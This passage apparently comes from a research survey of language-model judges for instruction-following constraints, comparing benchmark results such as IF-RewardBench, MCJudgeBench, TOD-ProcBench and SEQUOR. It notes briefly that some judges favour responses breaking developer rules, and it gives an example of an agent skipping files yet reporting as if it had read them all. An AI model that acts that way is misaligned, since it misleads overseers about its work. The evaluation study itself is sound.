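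Judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints than on constraints about style or social situation, where they also fell furthest behind people. A paragraph written in place of bullet points is therefore one of the easier violations for a generative judge to detect, though a judge that checked only the topic would miss it. Constraints that depend on a condition or an earlier step were harder to judge than independent ones. Judges also did worse on responses from stronger models, probably because those responses have fewer and subtler faults.

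Judges made some errors by applying the wrong instruction. About a fifth of the instructions with a system prompt come from a dataset in which the developer's system prompt often conflicts with the user's request and should take priority. When judges compared whole responses to these instructions, the rank correlation was −0.57 for GLM-4.6, −0.49 for Skywork and −0.47 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These three judges tended to prefer the response that obeyed the user and broke the developer's rule. The correlations for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were positive but low, at 0.21 and 0.16. A judge with a negative correlation here probably detected the difference between the responses but preferred the wrong one.

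### Partly satisfied constraints

A yes-or-no checklist cannot record that a response partly meets a constraint, for example when an instruction asks for a heading above every bullet point and one heading is missing. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) added a label for these cases. They had a small open model respond to 141 instructions, because stronger models would have broken too few constraints. People then labelled 555 of the 653 constraints as satisfied, 65 as violated and 33 as partly satisfied.

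The table shows how well several judges reproduced these labels. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare ones count as much as the common one. The last three columns give the share of labels that changed when the judge repeated the task five times, when the researchers rearranged the judge's prompt, and when they reworded the response. The top row is a hypothetical judge that labels everything as satisfied. The first three real judges had reasoning turned on.

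| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed on repeats | Changed with prompt | Changed with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfied" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

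Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge in the study, but it beat the hypothetical judge by less than one point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were less accurate than the hypothetical judge, although they were far better at finding violations. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when most constraints are satisfied.

The partial label was by far the hardest. Most judges labeled partly satisfied constraints "satisfied" more often than "partial". Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best macro-F1, must have scored low on it. Its three F1 scores add up to 1.91, so if it scored about 0.9 on satisfied constraints, the other two scores would average about 0.5, and the partial score would be the lower one. The benchmark has only 33 partly satisfied constraints, so small differences between judges on this label mean little.

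Rewording the response tests the judges on hard positives, because people had confirmed that every label still applied to the new wording. The judges changed 4% to 7% of their labels. The rewordings only substituted a few words or reordered sentences, so this test is easier than the full restatements on which Frias's similarity gate failed. The label changes also went in both directions, and many corrected an earlier mistake.

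### Altered procedures and deliberate violations

Other benchmarks create violations deliberately rather than collecting ones that models make. For *TOD-ProcBench*, Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) started from customer-service conversations and wrote out the procedure the agent should follow in each. For example, a customer with silver membership can return an item within six months, while a guest has 30 days.

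To make a violation, a language model alters the procedure and then changes the human agent's reply just enough to fit the altered version. It may change a number, replace an action with its opposite, or apply the rule for one kind of customer to another. In one example, the procedure allows up to 7 days for an order to arrive, and the violating reply tells the customer to wait 11. People confirmed that about 87% of these replies were real violations. The final test has 1,982 violating replies and the same number of compliant ones.

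Six language models judged the replies. Accuracy ranged from 68% for an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 50% for guessing. Ghazarian and colleagues do not report how many errors were missed violations and how many were false alarms. When the judges first wrote down the rule that a reply seemed to follow and then compared it with the procedure, accuracy fell for five of the six models.

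In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, judges caught almost every violation. The researchers took 500 constraints from real chatbot conversations, such as a ban on pronouns, and paired each with a task. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each wrote one answer meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it.

| Judge | Compliant answers accepted | Violating answers rejected |
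|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 84.9% | 98.1% |

This is the reverse of the pattern in IF-RewardBench, where judges recognised compliance well and missed violations. The two tests contain different shares of violations, but that cannot explain the reversal. If GLM-4.7 kept its SEQUOR error rates on data with a quarter of the constraints violated, its F1 for violations would be 0.88. Its predecessor, GLM-4.6, scored 0.53 on IF-RewardBench, and one new version is unlikely to have made that much difference.

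The kind of violation probably matters more. A model told to break a ban on pronouns will use plenty of them, while a model told to follow the ban might use one by accident. IF-RewardBench and MCJudgeBench contain accidental violations. TOD-ProcBench's violations are deliberate but small, since only one rule changes.

The labels also differ. Canaverde and colleagues labelled each answer according to what they had asked the model to do and checked only a subset by hand. Some answers labelled compliant may have broken the instructions, in which case the judges were right to reject them. TOD-ProcBench has a similar weakness. Its compliant replies come from human agents, who did not always take exactly the next step in the written procedure, but its prompt requires the judge to reject any reply that departs from that step.

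SEQUOR's constraints were also easier to judge, because Canaverde and colleagues had removed any constraint on which three language models often disagreed. Those three models were among the four judges in the table.

IF-RewardBench is therefore the better guide for a developer who wants to detect accidental failures. All the judges in these tests are older than today's leading models, so current judges may do better.

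### The benefit of checklists

IF-RewardBench gives the most direct evidence on whether a checklist helps. Each cell in the next table shows the rank correlation when the judge compared whole responses, followed by the correlation when it used a checklist.

| Judge | Single request | Longer conversation | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.56 |
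| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.41 → 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.26 → 0.41 | 0.21 → 0.42 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.26 → 0.43 | 0.19 → 0.41 |

For a single request, the checklist helped only GLM-4.6. It helped every judge with longer conversations and system prompts, where the judge otherwise has to work out which constraints still apply. Wen and colleagues likewise attribute the benefit to constraints being hard to identify in complex instructions. People had corrected every checklist, so developers may see a smaller gain if they use a language model's checklists uncorrected.

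The checklist's advantage also disappeared when judges had to choose the best of eight responses to each of 300 new requests. With a checklist, GPT-5 mini chose responses that met 83.8% of the constraints on average, compared with 85.7% when it compared whole responses. Eight of the twelve general language models in this test did better without the checklist. Ties are a likely reason, as they were for the image judges that Ramos and colleagues tested, because the researchers averaged the quality of all responses tied for first place.

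Errors also accumulate as a checklist gets longer. GLM-4.7 accepted 91.1% of SEQUOR's compliant answers when it checked each against one constraint. If its errors were independent, a response that met five constraints would pass all five checks $0.911^5 \approx 63\%$ of the time, so a developer who required a perfect score would reject more than a third of fully compliant responses.

More computation reduces some of these errors. When GLM-4.6 judged each item seven times and took the majority verdict, its rank correlation with a checklist rose from 0.42 to 0.48. The correlation fell to 0.28 when Wen and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning.

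A checklist matters most when the judge would not otherwise know the requirement. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs 2,830 questions from individual users with criteria for what each user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for factual accuracy and helpfulness, but the average scores on the user's own criteria were about 4.9 for the first kind and 1.5 for the second, out of 5.

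Judges that saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly at most 76% of the time. Part of that score may reflect style, since a simple classifier that used only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" reached 61% to 65%. Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time when it received the criteria and the user's history. It had also written the answers, which may have helped, but most of the gain must come from the criteria. Adding the user's history without the criteria tended to make judges worse.

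### Checking constraints with code

The short programs that can check training pairs for a word limit or a ban on digits can also replace the judge. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with 25 types of instruction that code can verify. Such a program gives the same verdict every time, which no judge in MCJudgeBench did. A search for digits would still miss "a quarter of marine species" unless the developer also searched for numbers written as words.

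Many constraints that sound mechanical are harder to check with a script. Wen and colleagues give the example of a request for ten titles of at most eight words each. A script can easily count the words, but it first has to find the titles in the response. Their benchmark treats a script's result as correct wherever a script exists, so it does not measure how much more accurate scripts are than judges.

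Code also can't verify that an instruction was followed if following it leaves no trace in the response. *The Compliance Gap* gives the example of telling an agent to read each file individually. An agent that skipped half the files could write the same report as one that read them all, so a developer would have to check a record of the agent's actions. A judge that reads only the final response can't detect the violation either, however it was trained.

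### Contrastive scorers on these tests

IF-RewardBench, MCJudgeBench, TOD-ProcBench and SEQUOR report no benchmark scores for dual encoders or for judges trained on shuffled pairs. They test general language models as judges, and IF-RewardBench also tests reward models. LLMBar used an embedding model only to help choose the neighbouring instructions. There is therefore no direct comparison between contrastive and generative judges on these constraints.

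The closest case is a single example in TOD-ProcBench that uses ComplianceScorer. Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained this scorer to judge whether a passage of conversation carries out a given step, such as verifying the customer's identity. The negative training examples pair a step with a passage from a different step, which a model can often reject by subject alone. In the TOD-ProcBench example, a customer disputes a fee, and the scorer passes all three of the agent's possible replies, although two break the rules for removing the fee.

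One example is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the training negatives may not be the only cause of the error. Min and colleagues designed the scorer to take the planned step and the passage as input, without the detailed conditions in TOD-ProcBench's procedures. If the scorer's input did not include the rule about fees, better negatives would not have helped.

Ma and colleagues tested models that score embeddings, but trained them on people's preferences instead of shuffled pairs. Without the user's history, five such models built on Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer between 49% and 68% of the time. Like the other judges in the main comparison, they were not given the criteria, so these results do not show whether a violation of a stated constraint can be detected from an embedding.
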